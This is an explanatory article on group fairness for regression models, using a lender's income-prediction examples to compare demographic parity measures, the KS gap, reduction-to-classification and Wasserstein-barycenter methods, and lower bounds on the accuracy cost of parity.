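# Group fairness in regression: why methods for binary decisions do not carry over, and how regressors are made fair when utility is a loss

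## From yes-or-no decisions to predicted numbers

Research on group fairness in machine learning compares how a model's predictions turn out for different groups of people, where a group is everyone who shares a value of a protected attribute such as sex or race. Most of its methods concern classifiers, which output a category, especially those with two outputs such as "approve" and "refuse". Regression is the prediction of a number, such as an income, a house price or the cost of a patient's care next year, and a model that does this is called a regressor. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) gives the size of a home loan and the price of an insurance premium as examples. It also gives one reason the field has favoured classifiers, which is that they can be checked by comparing a few rates between groups, while a regressor's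 outputs do not yield such rates.

A lender might at first use a model to approve or refuse loans. Later it might want a model that predicts each applicant's income, so that it can decide how much to lend.

### Loss, and the best possible regressor

The lender knows each applicant's features X (such as job and past debts) and group A. For past applicants, it also knows the outcome Y. The model f turns features into a prediction f(X). A loss measures how bad one prediction is. For a yes-or-no decision, the usual loss is 0 if the decision was right and 1 if it was wrong, and accuracy is the share of right decisions.

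The usual choice for incomes is the squared loss, (Y − f(X))². If the model predicts 42,000 dollars for someone who earns 50,000, then in thousands the error is 8 and the loss is 64. The average loss over all applicants, E[(Y − f(X))²], is the mean squared error, or MSE. The average loss over one group, E[(Y − f(X))² | A = a], is that group's loss.

Even the best model makes errors, because people with identical files can earn different incomes. Suppose two applicants have identical files, but one earns 30,000 dollars and the other 50,000. The model has to predict the same number c for both. The average squared loss is then the variance of their incomes plus (mean − c)², so the best prediction is the mean, 40,000. With incomes measured in thousands of dollars, this leaves a loss of 100 for each applicant. The Bayes regressor, f*(x) = E[Y | X = x], predicts the mean income for every possible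 file. It is a theoretical model because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification*, a finite dataset with many features will contain few or no people for some combinations, so nobody can simply compute the averages.

The same formula covers the lender's first model. If Y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, the Bayes regressor gives the probability of repayment, and the most accurate decision rule approves everyone whose probability is above one half. (A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would use a higher cutoff.) A classifier is therefore often a regressor with a cutoff added. When the lender predicts incomes instead, it drops the cutoff and acts on the predicted number itself.

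### Three criteria for a yes-or-no decision

In an invented example, a lender has 200 applicants, 100 in each of two groups, and knows whether each would repay, even those it refused.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 6 |
| Refused, would repay | 12 | 16 |
| Refused, would default | 30 | 54 |
| Selection rate (approved among all) | 58/100 = 58% | 30/100 = 30% |
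| True positive rate (approved among those who would repay) | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% |
| False positive rate (approved among those who would default) | 10/40 = 25% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Accuracy (right decisions among all) | 78/100 = 78% | 78/100 = 78% |
| Would repay, among the approved | 48/58 = 83% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Would default, among the refused | 30/42 = 71% | 54/70 = 77% |

Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group. For a binary decision this means equal selection rates, so the lender fails, with 58% against 30%. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) connects this criterion with the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, a looser standard under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender fails this too, with a ratio of 52%. The standard objection to demographic parity is that equal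 rates can hide differences in how carefully people are selected from each group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but diligently from one and carelessly from the other. More of the careless hires will do badly, so the second group will acquire a poor track record because of how the company hired.

Separation requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome. For binary decisions it is also called equalized odds, and it requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The lender fails both requirements. It refuses 40% of creditworthy applicants in group 2 but only 20% in group 1. Separation exposes this kind of harm because it compares how often each group is subject to mistakes. Critics reply that when groups repay at different rates, even an optimal predictor will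 generally have different error rates across groups, so equalizing them means making worse predictions than necessary for some group.

Sufficiency reverses the condition by requiring true outcomes to be independent of group among people with the same prediction. Approved applicants should be equally likely to repay in both groups, and refused applicants equally likely to default. The lender comes close, with repayment rates of 83% and 80% among approved applicants and default rates of 71% and 77% among those refused. Scores from ordinary training often come this close to sufficiency. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on US census data to predict whether people had high incomes, with no fairness intervention. A given score corresponded to nearly the same chance of high income in each of the large racial groups they checked. They conclude that requiring sufficiency may change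 little in practice.

When outcomes are binary and groups repay at different rates, no useful but imperfect classifier can satisfy any two of these criteria exactly. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that the conflict between separation-type and sufficiency-type criteria need not extend to regression.

### Three interventions, and what each one relies on

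**Reweighting the data.** Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, sort the training examples into four cells, one for each combination of group and label. If group and label were unrelated, each cell's expected share of the data would be the group's share times the label's share. Each example is weighted by its cell's expected share divided by its observed share, the formula given in Holistic AI's *Reweighing* documentation. Of the lender's 200 applicants, half belong to group 2 and half would repay, so the expected number of repaying members of group 2 is 50. There are only 40, so each gets a weight of 1.25, while the 60 repaying members of group 1 each get 0.83. After weighting, both groups repay at the same 50% rate, which makes equal rates in the predictions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Any learning algorithm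 that accepts weights can train on the result, and the lender needs to know people's groups only during training. The method relies on having a few cells with many people in each. If the label is income to the nearest dollar, most cells hold one person or nobody. The version in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, takes datasets with binary labels.

A lender can constrain rates during training by asking for the most accurate classifier whose selection rates (or true positive rates) differ between groups by no more than some tolerance. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, summarise an influential method from 2018 as a game between a predictor and an adversary. The adversary sets a penalty for each violated constraint. If group 2's approval rate is too low, refusing its members is penalised more heavily, and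 the predictor retrains under the new penalties with an ordinary classification algorithm. This repeats until the violations are small. A variant fixes the penalties in advance, which means choosing how to trade accuracy against unfairness instead of setting a maximum level of unfairness. The game needs a finite list of rates, each with its own penalty. This was a problem for Agarwal and colleagues when they moved to regression, because demographic parity for a continuous prediction requires the groups to match at every possible threshold, which makes the number of constraints uncountable.

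**Separate cutoffs.** The lender can also leave its trained model unchanged and approve group 2 at a lower score than group 1. As the cutoff falls, the first decisions to change are the ones the model was least sure of, so the first steps toward equality should reduce accuracy only slightly. Kamiran and Calders tested this on census income data with three kinds of classifier, and moving cutoffs reduced accuracy considerably less than changing decisions at random. They still set the method aside because it uses a person's group at the moment of decision, which they considered legally risky and at odds with the purpose. The choice of criterion also matters a great deal. In a lending case study, Barocas and colleagues use credit scores of 174,047 people from 2003 and assume that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Cutoffs that equalise approval rates give the Black group a false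 positive rate more than three times that of the Asian group. The method also requires a cutoff to move. A lender that approves everyone above a predicted income of 40,000 dollars could adjust that cutoff for each group, but the adjustment would not help at a cutoff of 60,000, and it would do nothing for a loan amount that rises smoothly with predicted income.

### Same predictions, or equally good predictions?

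In the table, the model is 78% accurate for both groups, although it approves one almost twice as often as the other. Giving groups the same predictions is different from predicting equally well for them, and a model can do one without the other.

A regressor that predicts incomes can also satisfy demographic parity without having equal group losses, or the reverse. Suppose three members of group 1 earn 20, 40 and 60 thousand dollars, and three members of group 2 earn 35, 40 and 45. A regressor that predicts 40 for everyone is not useful, but it satisfies demographic parity perfectly because both groups get identical predictions. Its group losses are about 267 and 17. A regressor that predicts every income exactly has a loss of zero in both groups, but its predictions differ between the groups as much as the incomes do.

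Equalized odds concerns errors, but it does not settle the second question. If both of the lender's groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, accuracy is 84% in group 1 and 86% in group 2, because the groups contain different numbers of people who would repay.

*Fairness in Machine Learning*, a broad survey by Caton and Haas (2020), mixes up the two questions. For classifiers, it describes parity-based measures as comparisons of how often each group gets the positive prediction. In its short passage on regression, it describes them as attempts to equalise the loss across groups. It cites *Fair Regression* for this, but that paper defines statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) in terms of predictions and has a different definition for losses.

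### A small literature with an ambiguous name

Caton and Haas sort the methods for binary classification into eleven families and give fair regression one subsection. They say this is because the disputes that started the field were about binary decisions (hire or not, lend or not) and because a binary outcome is easier to handle mathematically. The neglect of regression is a little odd historically, since much of the fairness research of the 1960s and 1970s dealt with test scores and a continuous outcome. Elzayn and Goldin still describe work on non-binary prediction as "small but growing", and Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, find that researchers generally assume binary groups and binary labels and force other data into that form.

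Agarwal and colleagues observe that decision makers often work with continuous scores, and that practitioners tend to resist tools that give them a yes or a no because such tools limit their autonomy. They minimise the average loss while requiring either that the prediction be independent of group or that no group's loss exceed a set limit, a condition they call bounded group loss. They give a separate algorithm for each condition.

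In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) address only the second question. They report "relatively few discussions" of fair regression before theirs. They define fairness as a small group utility disparity, meaning that the model predicts about equally well for each group. They aim to reduce this disparity without raising the overall loss or knowing anyone's group during training. They add that it is typically not meaningful to test such models on other group fairness measures. This seems right as a description of the method's aim, but a lender that deployed such a model would still be accountable for its predictions as well as its errors.

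The term "fair regression" sometimes covers yes-or-no outcomes, because logistic regression predicts the probability of a "yes". Agarwal and colleagues count it as fair regression because the prediction is a real number even when the label is 0 or 1. Nakamoto and colleagues use the term for a method that produces a classifier. It predicts whether patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to end-stage disease, and it penalises differences in true positive rates between a reference group and Black, Hispanic non-white and Asian patients. They report substantially better fairness for several of these groups with no appreciable loss of overall fit. Their framework also allows continuous outcomes, with the difference in average error as the measure of unfairness, but those formulas are in a web appendix and the main demonstration does not use them. The kidney result is therefore good evidence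 about binary prediction but little evidence about a model that predicts incomes, for which a true positive rate does not exist until someone chooses a cutoff.

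## Equal selection rates and equal distributions of predictions

A selection rate, like a true positive rate, is defined only after someone chooses a cutoff, and this changes what demographic parity requires of a regressor. When outputs are binary, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", a group's average output is its selection rate. That average fixes the whole distribution, because if 30% of the outputs are 1, the other 70% must be 0. Two groups with equal averages therefore have identical distributions, and parity between them is a single equation. When outputs are predicted numbers, the average does not determine the distribution. Predicted incomes that average 50,000 dollars could be 50,000 for everyone, or 20,000 for half the group and 80,000 for the rest. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Law 144* that parity then requires one equation for each possible cutoff.

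### Equal averages with unequal chances

Filippi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two normal distributions that have the same mean but different spreads. For the lender, suppose predicted incomes average 50,000 dollars in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars in group 1 and 15,000 dollars in group 2.

| Cutoff (thousands of dollars) | Group 1 above it | Group 2 above it | Difference (percentage points) | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
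|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.997% | 90.9% | 9.1 | 91% |
| 42 | 94.5% | 70.3% | 24.2 | 74% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 52 | 34.5% | 44.7% | 10.2 | 77% |
| 58 | 5.5% | 29.7% | 24.2 | 18% |
| 70 | 0.003% | 9.1% | 9.1 | 0.03% |

The two groups have equal averages, and a lender that approves everyone above 50,000 dollars approves half of each group. With a cutoff of 70,000 dollars, it would approve 9.1% of group 2 but only about 0.003% of group 1. With a cutoff of 30,000 dollars, the advantage reverses, and the lender would approve almost everyone in group 1 but reject about 9% of group 2.

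The spreads of the predictions can differ even if the groups have the same distribution of true incomes. If the lender's files contain little useful information about members of group 1, the most accurate prediction for each of them is close to the mean. Some of them may earn 80,000 dollars, but the model cannot identify them, so a high cutoff excludes nearly all of them.

Early work on fair regression dealt mainly with averages. Calders (2013) derived linear models that minimise squared error under constraints on the mean outcome or on the residuals (the differences between outcomes and predictions), and tested them on crime prediction. Some later methods required predictions to be uncorrelated with group. With two groups, this is the same as requiring equal means, because the covariance between prediction and group membership is p(1 − p) times the difference in group means, where p is the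 share of people in group 2. A method that checks only means or correlations would accept the predictions in the table.

*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) calls equality of means "weak" demographic parity and equality of whole distributions "strong" demographic parity. It shows that, for linear models with normally distributed features, unfairness is the variance of the group means plus the variance of the group standard deviations. In the lender's example, with groups of equal size and incomes in thousands, the means contribute 0 and the standard deviations contribute 25, so a constraint on the means misses all of the unfairness.

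Matching the standard deviations as well as the means equalises selection rates at every threshold if both distributions are normal, but not in general. Suppose half of group 2 has predictions normally distributed around 20 and the other half around 80, each with a standard deviation of 10. If group 1's predictions were normally distributed with the same overall mean and standard deviation as group 2's (50 and 31.6), 26% of group 1 would be above 70, compared with 42% of group 2.

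### Parity at every cutoff

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a group's predictions gives the share of them at or below each value z, written F_a(z) = P[f(X) ≤ z | A = a]. Demographic parity for a regressor requires every group to have the same CDF. This is equivalent to statistical independence between the prediction f(X) and the group A, because the CDF determines the probability of every range of predictions.

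As Agarwal and colleagues note, any yes-or-no rule that applies a cutoff to such a regressor also satisfies parity. The lender could move its cutoff from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars without a new fairness adjustment. The same holds for a loan amount that depends only on predicted income, but not if the lender combines the prediction with something else that differs between groups, such as savings.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) gap is a common measure of how far a regressor is from parity. For two groups, it is the largest vertical distance between their CDFs, sup_z |F_1(z) − F_2(z)|, which is the largest difference in selection rates that any cutoff could produce. In the table, it is about 0.24, at cutoffs near 42 and 58. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) uses this two-group version to evaluate methods for several kinds of regression. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare each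 group with the whole population, which gives 0.12 in the same example if the groups are equally large. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

The KS gap does not measure how far apart predictions are in dollars. If a model predicts 40,000 for everyone in group 1 and 40,001 for everyone in group 2, the gap is 1, its maximum. The gap is also noisy in small samples. With 100 people in each group, two samples from the same distribution will show a gap of about 0.19 or more roughly one time in twenty.

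Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairMT*, observe that regression has no universally adopted measure of group fairness and list the KS gap among several in use. They choose to reduce differences in error between groups, arguing that this also brings the distributions of predictions closer together. This isn't always true, since even a perfectly accurate regressor can fail demographic parity.

Tierny and colleagues used the KS gap to compare linear methods on real data. One dataset covers more than 130,000 intensive-care patients, with a vital sign as the outcome and ethnicity as the protected attribute. An ordinary linear model had a gap of 0.15. A 2023 method that allows for different feature means but assumes equal feature variances had a gap of 0.13, with wide variation between runs. Their own method, which also adjusts for spread, reduced the gap to 0.03 and raised the root mean squared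 error only from 10.3 to 10.4. On data about crime in US communities, the 2023 method reduced the gap from 0.61 to 0.20 and theirs reduced it to 0.12, but both raised the error from 0.15 to 0.19. Leaving the protected attribute out of the linear model reduced the crime gap only to 0.55.

### Turning one regression into many classifications

To train a regressor under this condition, Agarwal and colleagues first reduce it to a finite list of constraints. They scale outcomes and predictions to lie between 0 and 1, place N equally spaced cutoffs in that range, and round each prediction down to the nearest cutoff. Rounded predictions cannot fall between cutoffs, so parity at these N cutoffs implies parity at every possible cutoff. The user also sets a slack ε for each group, the largest difference allowed between that group's selection rate and the population's at any cutoff. Two groups and 40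 cutoffs give 160 inequalities, because each difference has an upper and a lower limit.

Each cutoff then becomes a classification problem. For every person and every cutoff z, the algorithm decides whether the prediction should be at least z. On a grid of tenths, a prediction of 0.5 means "yes" at every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5 and "no" from 0.6 upwards. A "yes" at z moves the prediction up by one step, and its cost is the resulting change in the loss, multiplied by N to remove the effect of the step size. If the loss is (Y − f(X))²/2, the cost is z − Y. For someone whose scaled income is 0.5, a "yes" at 0.3 has a cost of −0.2, which means it reduces the loss, while a "yes" at 0.8 has a cost of 0.3. Adding up a person's costs gives the loss of the rounded prediction, apart from a constant and a small rounding error. Learning from examples with such costs is called cost-sensitive classification.

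The answers for one person must be consistent, since anyone who earns at least 60,000 dollars also earns at least 50,000. Agarwal and colleagues ensure this by allowing only classifiers that compare a single predicted number with z.

The lender can enforce parity with the same game between a predictor and an adversary that it could already use for approval rates. The adversary now has a penalty for each combination of group, cutoff and direction of violation. If too few members of group 2 pass the cutoff at 0.6, the loss for a "yes" at that cutoff falls for group 2 and rises for everyone else. Retraining stops when neither the predictor nor the adversary could improve its result by more than a small tolerance.

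The algorithm returns all the regressors from these rounds. To make each prediction, the lender draws one of them at random, so two applicants with identical files can receive different predicted incomes. Parity holds for the collection as a whole, but a single regressor may violate the constraints, so the lender can't draw one and use it for everybody. Averaging the regressors' predictions would not guarantee parity either, because an average has a different distribution from a random draw.

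With enough data, the result comes close to the lowest loss that the constraints allow. The amount by which it may exceed the allowed violation for a group shrinks as the group gets larger, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

### The cost of rounding

Rounding adds at most 1/N to the loss, or 0.025 for a grid of 40. This bound covers many kinds of loss, so it is much looser than necessary for squared loss. If a regressor predicts the mean outcome correctly for each file, moving every prediction by up to 0.025 adds no more than 0.025²/2, or about 0.0003, to the squared loss. Customers would still see the steps, which are 5,000 dollars each if incomes run from 0 to 200,000 dollars.

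The larger drawback is computation, because n people and N cutoffs make nN training examples. With 40 cutoffs, a thousand applicants become 40,000 examples, and the predictor has to retrain on them in every round. Agarwal and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs only n examples. They find the prediction for each person that minimizes the loss plus the penalties, then fit a least-squares regression to these targets. On 1,000 law students, one round of training took 18.9 seconds with the full set of classification examples and about 3.5 seconds with the shortcut. The shortcut is a heuristic, so it may miss the best response to the penalties.

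A finer grid also needs more data. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that adjusts the predictions of a finished model on a grid of K points. Its bound on the added loss shrinks in proportion to 1/K, but its bound on the remaining unfairness contains the term K²/N, where N is now the number of people in the adjustment sample. The paper suggests setting K to the cube root of N, so a grid of 40 points would need 64,000 people. Its simulations use 201 points and only 4,000 people, so the rule is probably much stricter than practice requires.

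### The 2019 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their algorithm on three standard datasets. They used the Adult data (48,842 records) to predict the probability that someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, with gender as the protected attribute. They used the law school data (20,649 records) to predict students' grades, comparing white with non-white students. The third dataset describes 1,994 US communities, and they used it to predict the violent crime rate, grouping communities by whether most residents are white. They also drew samples of 2,000 records from the two larger datasets. They split each dataset in half for training and testing, and used a grid of size 40.

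The learners were linear models and, on the full Adult and law school data, ensembles of decision trees. All versions of the algorithm reduced the KS gap significantly, mostly with little effect on the overall loss, though the trade-off was larger on the crime data. On the tasks with squared loss, the algorithm did better than a linear method from 2016 that only removes correlation with group, as the two-normals example would suggest.

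On the Adult data, however, the new algorithm did slightly worse than an earlier algorithm for fair classification, which enforces parity at a single cutoff. This was true even when the measure was the gap across all cutoffs, and the difference was statistically significant on the full dataset. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to the limitations of their shortcuts. The result also suggests that on some data, constraining one well-placed cutoff makes most of the distribution of predictions similar across groups.

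These results are seven years old and come from three small tabular datasets, only two of which had a truly continuous outcome. They show that the reduction works with ordinary learning software, but not how much accuracy a regressor must lose to satisfy parity, which depends on the most accurate regressor that satisfies it.

### Parity at fewer cutoffs

A lender that uses only two cutoffs may not need parity at every possible cutoff. Charpentier and colleagues require it only at chosen cutoffs or quantiles. They note that employers report medians and quartiles under pay-reporting rules in Britain and the European Union, and that US lending audits commonly compare approval rates at the cutoffs in use. In their simulations, matching the whole distributions made the groups' predictions overlap almost completely but could distort them substantially. Matching at three cutoffs left more of the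 original predictions intact. On the crime data, matching only at chosen points typically reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distributions.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, apply the constraint only to the tails of the distribution, for uses where very high or very low predictions are the concern. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) constrains the whole distribution but lets the groups differ by up to a set distance. In a test on 2018 census survey data from California, with this distance set to half its maximum, the three groups' distributions remained visibly distinct.

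Checking parity at only a few cutoffs can miss differences between groups at other cutoffs. The two normal distributions, for example, satisfy parity at 50,000 dollars but fail badly at 70,000. Charpentier and colleagues warn that poorly chosen cutoffs can hide such disparities, and they recommend publishing the choice of cutoffs and testing others. Checking a short list in this way seems a reasonable compromise for a lender with a fixed policy, but it is a poor one for a lender that sells its scores to companies whose cutoffs it does not know.

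### A four-fifths rule for a predicted amount

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Its legal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to NT Lakis, the federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, with limited practical effect on private employers. The National Law Review reported that the federal employment commission planned final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers could still be liable for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected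 group. They will therefore still need a way to measure such harm.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city had to decide what the ratio means for a score when it wrote the rules. The first draft compared the groups' mean scores. The revised version compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. For the two normal distributions, both ratios equal 1. The law sets no minimum for either ratio, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), an account by auditors, confirms that a result below 80% leads to no action.

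A ratio of means also depends on where the scale puts zero. If two groups have mean scores of 30 and 50, the ratio is 60%. Adding 100 to every score raises the ratio to 87% without changing anyone's rank. Predicted dollars have a natural zero, so the ratio makes more sense for them than for hiring scores.

Filippi and colleagues tested the city's measures on the scores of 77,460 job candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and selected everyone who scored above 50 out of 100. They examined each model by gender and by ethnicity, which made 20 cases. In four of these, using the median as the cutoff gave a different result under the four-fifths rule than the company's real cutoff did for at least one group, and in three of the four, a violation at the real cutoff did not show up at the median. With one model, Black candidates' mean score was 84% of the top group's, which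 would pass, but their selection rate at the real cutoff was only 70% of the top group's.

One replacement they propose is the share of possible cutoffs at which a group passes the four-fifths rule, which was 33% for Black candidates under that model. When the cutoff is known, they recommend treating the problem as a yes-or-no decision, to which the ordinary rule applies.

Requiring a ratio of at least 80% at every cutoff would be much stricter. In the lender's example, the ratio is 89% at a cutoff of 51,000 dollars but below 80% at 52,000. If both groups' predictions are normally distributed and differ in mean or spread, the ratio falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, so only exact parity would pass. A limit on the KS gap is much more lenient at high cutoffs, because it restricts differences instead of ratios. A limit of 0.10 between groups would allow the selection rates at a cutoff of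 70,000 dollars, where group 1 has almost no chance of being selected.

If the lender hands out the predicted amount, for instance as a loan limit, the closest equivalent is that each group's average amount should be at least 80% of the highest group's. This ratio doesn't measure how the money is spread within each group, so the distributions need to be compared too. For an insurance premium, the ratio has to be reversed, because the group with the highest average premium is the worst off and the usual ratio would flag the group that pays least.

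## The most accurate regressor with the same predictions in every group

Many regressors satisfy demographic parity, including one that predicts the same income for everybody, so a lender would want the most accurate of them. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for the one with the lowest squared loss in the aware setting, where a model may use a person's group when it predicts. The formula takes the best unconstrained prediction, f\*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a], and then corrects it, much as separate cutoffs correct the decisions of a trained classifier.

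### Keeping ranks and changing amounts

Suppose the lender's two groups are equally large and its best predictions are normally distributed within each group. The predictions have a mean of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000 in group 1, and a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000 in group 2. Parity requires the same distribution in both groups, so the lender has to choose that distribution and decide who receives which value from it.

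Assigning the values in each group's original order adds the least expected squared loss. If two members of group 1 have predictions of 30 and 50, and the lender has to give them 45 and 65, keeping the order adds 15² + 15² = 450 to their expected squared loss, while reversing it adds 35² + 5² = 1,250.

People at the same rank in their own groups then receive the same number. The median member's prediction is 40 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. The number with the smallest average squared distance from both is their mean, 50. If the groups differ in size, the mean is weighted by each group's share of the population.

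| Rank within own group | Group 1 before | Group 2 before | Both groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd percentile | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 16th percentile | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 50th percentile | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 84th percentile | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| 98th percentile | 60 | 100 | 80 |

The common distribution is normal, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. A prediction of 50 is at the 84th percentile of group 1, so it becomes 65. The same prediction is at the 31st percentile of group 2, so it becomes 42.5 there.

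The general formula uses F_a, the CDF of group a's predictions, and its inverse, the quantile function Q_a. For example, Q_a(0.84) is the prediction that 84% of group a do not exceed. If p_b is the population share of group b, the corrected prediction is

g\*(x, a) = Σ_b p_b Q_b(F_a(f\*(x, a))).

F_a turns a person's original prediction into a rank, each Q_b gives the prediction at that rank in group b, and the sum averages the results. The theorem assumes that each group's predictions have a density, which rules out ties.

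A cutoff of 65 on the corrected predictions approves the top 16% of each group. This is equivalent to cutoffs of 50 for group 1 and 80 for group 2 on the original predictions. The corrected regressor thus gives a pair of group-specific cutoffs for every approval rate, and it can also be used to set a loan amount, which involves no cutoff.

### What parity adds to the error

The common distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of distributions. The Wasserstein-2 distance comes from pairing the values of two distributions so that the average squared difference is as small as possible, and then taking the square root of that average. For predicted numbers, the best pairing matches equal ranks, so

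W₂²(ν₁, ν₂) = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du.

Unlike the KS gap, this distance is in dollars. The barycenter is the distribution ν that minimizes the weighted sum Σ_a p_a W₂²(ν_a, ν), where ν_a is the distribution of the original predictions in group a. Chzhen and colleagues prove that requiring parity raises the mean squared error by exactly this minimum.

With two groups, the added error simplifies to p₁p₂W₂²(ν₁, ν₂). The squared distance between the lender's two normal distributions is 20² + 10² = 500, so the MSE rises by a quarter of 500, or 125. Of this, 100 comes from moving the means and 25 from changing the spreads. If the unconstrained model had an MSE of 100, its root mean squared error would rise from 10,000 to 15,000 dollars. Other ways of reaching parity raise the MSE more. Predicting 50 for everyone adds 350, and drawing each person's prediction at random from the common distribution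 adds 575.

When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's predictions move further. If group 1 made up 80% of applicants, the common distribution would have a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 12. The added error would be 20 in group 1 and 320 in group 2, and the overall MSE would rise by 80. Parity can therefore create a large difference in group losses even if the original model predicted equally well for both groups.

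Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries, where f\* is the current market salary and may reflect discrimination. People who rank equally within their groups should receive the same pay, a weighted average of their market salaries. Chzhen and colleagues also calculate the extra cost of paying one such pair fairly. With the 80% and 20% groups, the median members' market salaries add up to 100 and their fair salaries to 88, so the employer saves 12 on the pair. Total payroll stays the same, however, because group 1 has four members for each member of group 2, so four people gain 4 each for every person who loses 16.

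### Correcting a finished model

In practice, the lender has only an estimate of f\*. The procedure from Chzhen and colleagues works with any trained regressor and needs extra data with features and groups but no outcomes. It splits each group's extra data in half, one half for finding ranks and the other for looking up values, and sorts the predictions in each half. For a new applicant, it finds the rank of the prediction within the applicant's group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and averages these values. It breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction.

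This is much simpler than the 2019 reduction to classification, which retrains a model in every round. The fairness guarantee also holds for any base model, however inaccurate. The expected KS gap between two groups is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's extra sample. This bound is about 0.06 with 10,000 people, but about 0.6 with 100, which is too large to guarantee much. Accuracy still depends on the base model, because the correction keeps the model's ranking of people even when that ranking is poor.

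*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* extends the approach to losses other than squared loss. In its analysis for two groups, the estimate of the common quantile function converges more slowly than the estimates of people's ranks, so its error dominates the bound on the final error.

### A lower bound when group outcomes differ

The barycenter formula gives the cost of parity relative to the best unconstrained predictions. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, instead bounds the total error from below, using only the distributions of true outcomes. The theorem concerns attribute-blind regressors, which cannot use group when they predict. If such a regressor satisfies parity, then

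RMSE in group 1 + RMSE in group 2 ≥ W₂(outcomes in group 1, outcomes in group 2),

where RMSE is the root mean squared error.

By the triangle inequality, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' outcomes is at most the sum of the distances from group 1's outcomes to group 1's predictions, from group 1's predictions to group 2's predictions, and from group 2's predictions to group 2's outcomes. Parity makes the second distance zero. The first and third are each at most that group's RMSE, because the Wasserstein distance uses the best possible pairing, and matching each person's prediction with their own outcome is one of the pairings allowed. The argument also works for regressors that use group.

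A similar bound holds for average absolute error. The two groups' average errors must add up to at least the difference between their mean outcomes. If true incomes average 40,000 dollars in one group and 60,000 in the other, the average errors must add up to at least 20,000, so at least one is 10,000 or more. Better features cannot remove this error. If the outcome distributions are identical, the bound is zero.

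The RMSE bound is tight. If the lender's original predictions were perfect, the barycenter regressor would have an RMSE of about 11.2 in each group, and the sum would equal the distance of 22.4. With noisy outcomes, the bound can be much less informative. Zhao's version for the error above the unavoidable level takes the distance between the groups' best predictions and subtracts twice the sum of the two groups' unavoidable RMSEs. If the unavoidable RMSE is 10 in each group, the bound is 22.4 − 40, which is negative and so rules nothing out. The barycenter formula still gives an added MSE of 125.

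Zhao also warns against judging a fair regressor by its overall error. The corresponding bound on overall error is the distance multiplied by the smaller group's population share, so it is close to zero when one group is small. If the original predictions were perfect and the minority made up 10% of the population, parity would raise the overall MSE in the lender's example to only 45, but the minority's MSE would be 405 and the majority's 5. Zhao recommends the balanced error rate, which averages the group errors with equal weights.

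Zhao tested a neural network on the law school data with this balanced objective and a penalty on the distance between the groups' internal representations. Over five runs, the strongest penalty reduced the KS gap from 0.296 to 0.048 and the difference in group errors from 0.011 to 0.006, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. A weaker penalty reduced the overall error to 0.030, which Zhao attributes to a side effect of the training method. These results are compatible with the bound, because a model's error can already be well above the minimum that parity requires.

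Zhao argues that requiring parity increases the error of an attribute-blind regressor less than that of an aware regressor, which uses group. This needs qualifying, because the blind regressor's increase can be smaller just because it started with more error. In an example from the paper, the features have the same distribution in both groups, and outcomes are one unit below a common formula in one group and one unit above it in the other. The best blind regressor predicts the common formula, so it already satisfies parity and its error does not increase. The best aware regressor is perfect without parity, but with parity it must predict the common formula too, so both end up with the same errors. If the features alone determine the outcome, both start out perfect. Parity then cannot increase the blind regressor's error less, because an aware regressor can make the same predictions as any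 fair blind one.

### When the best regressor gives the best decisions

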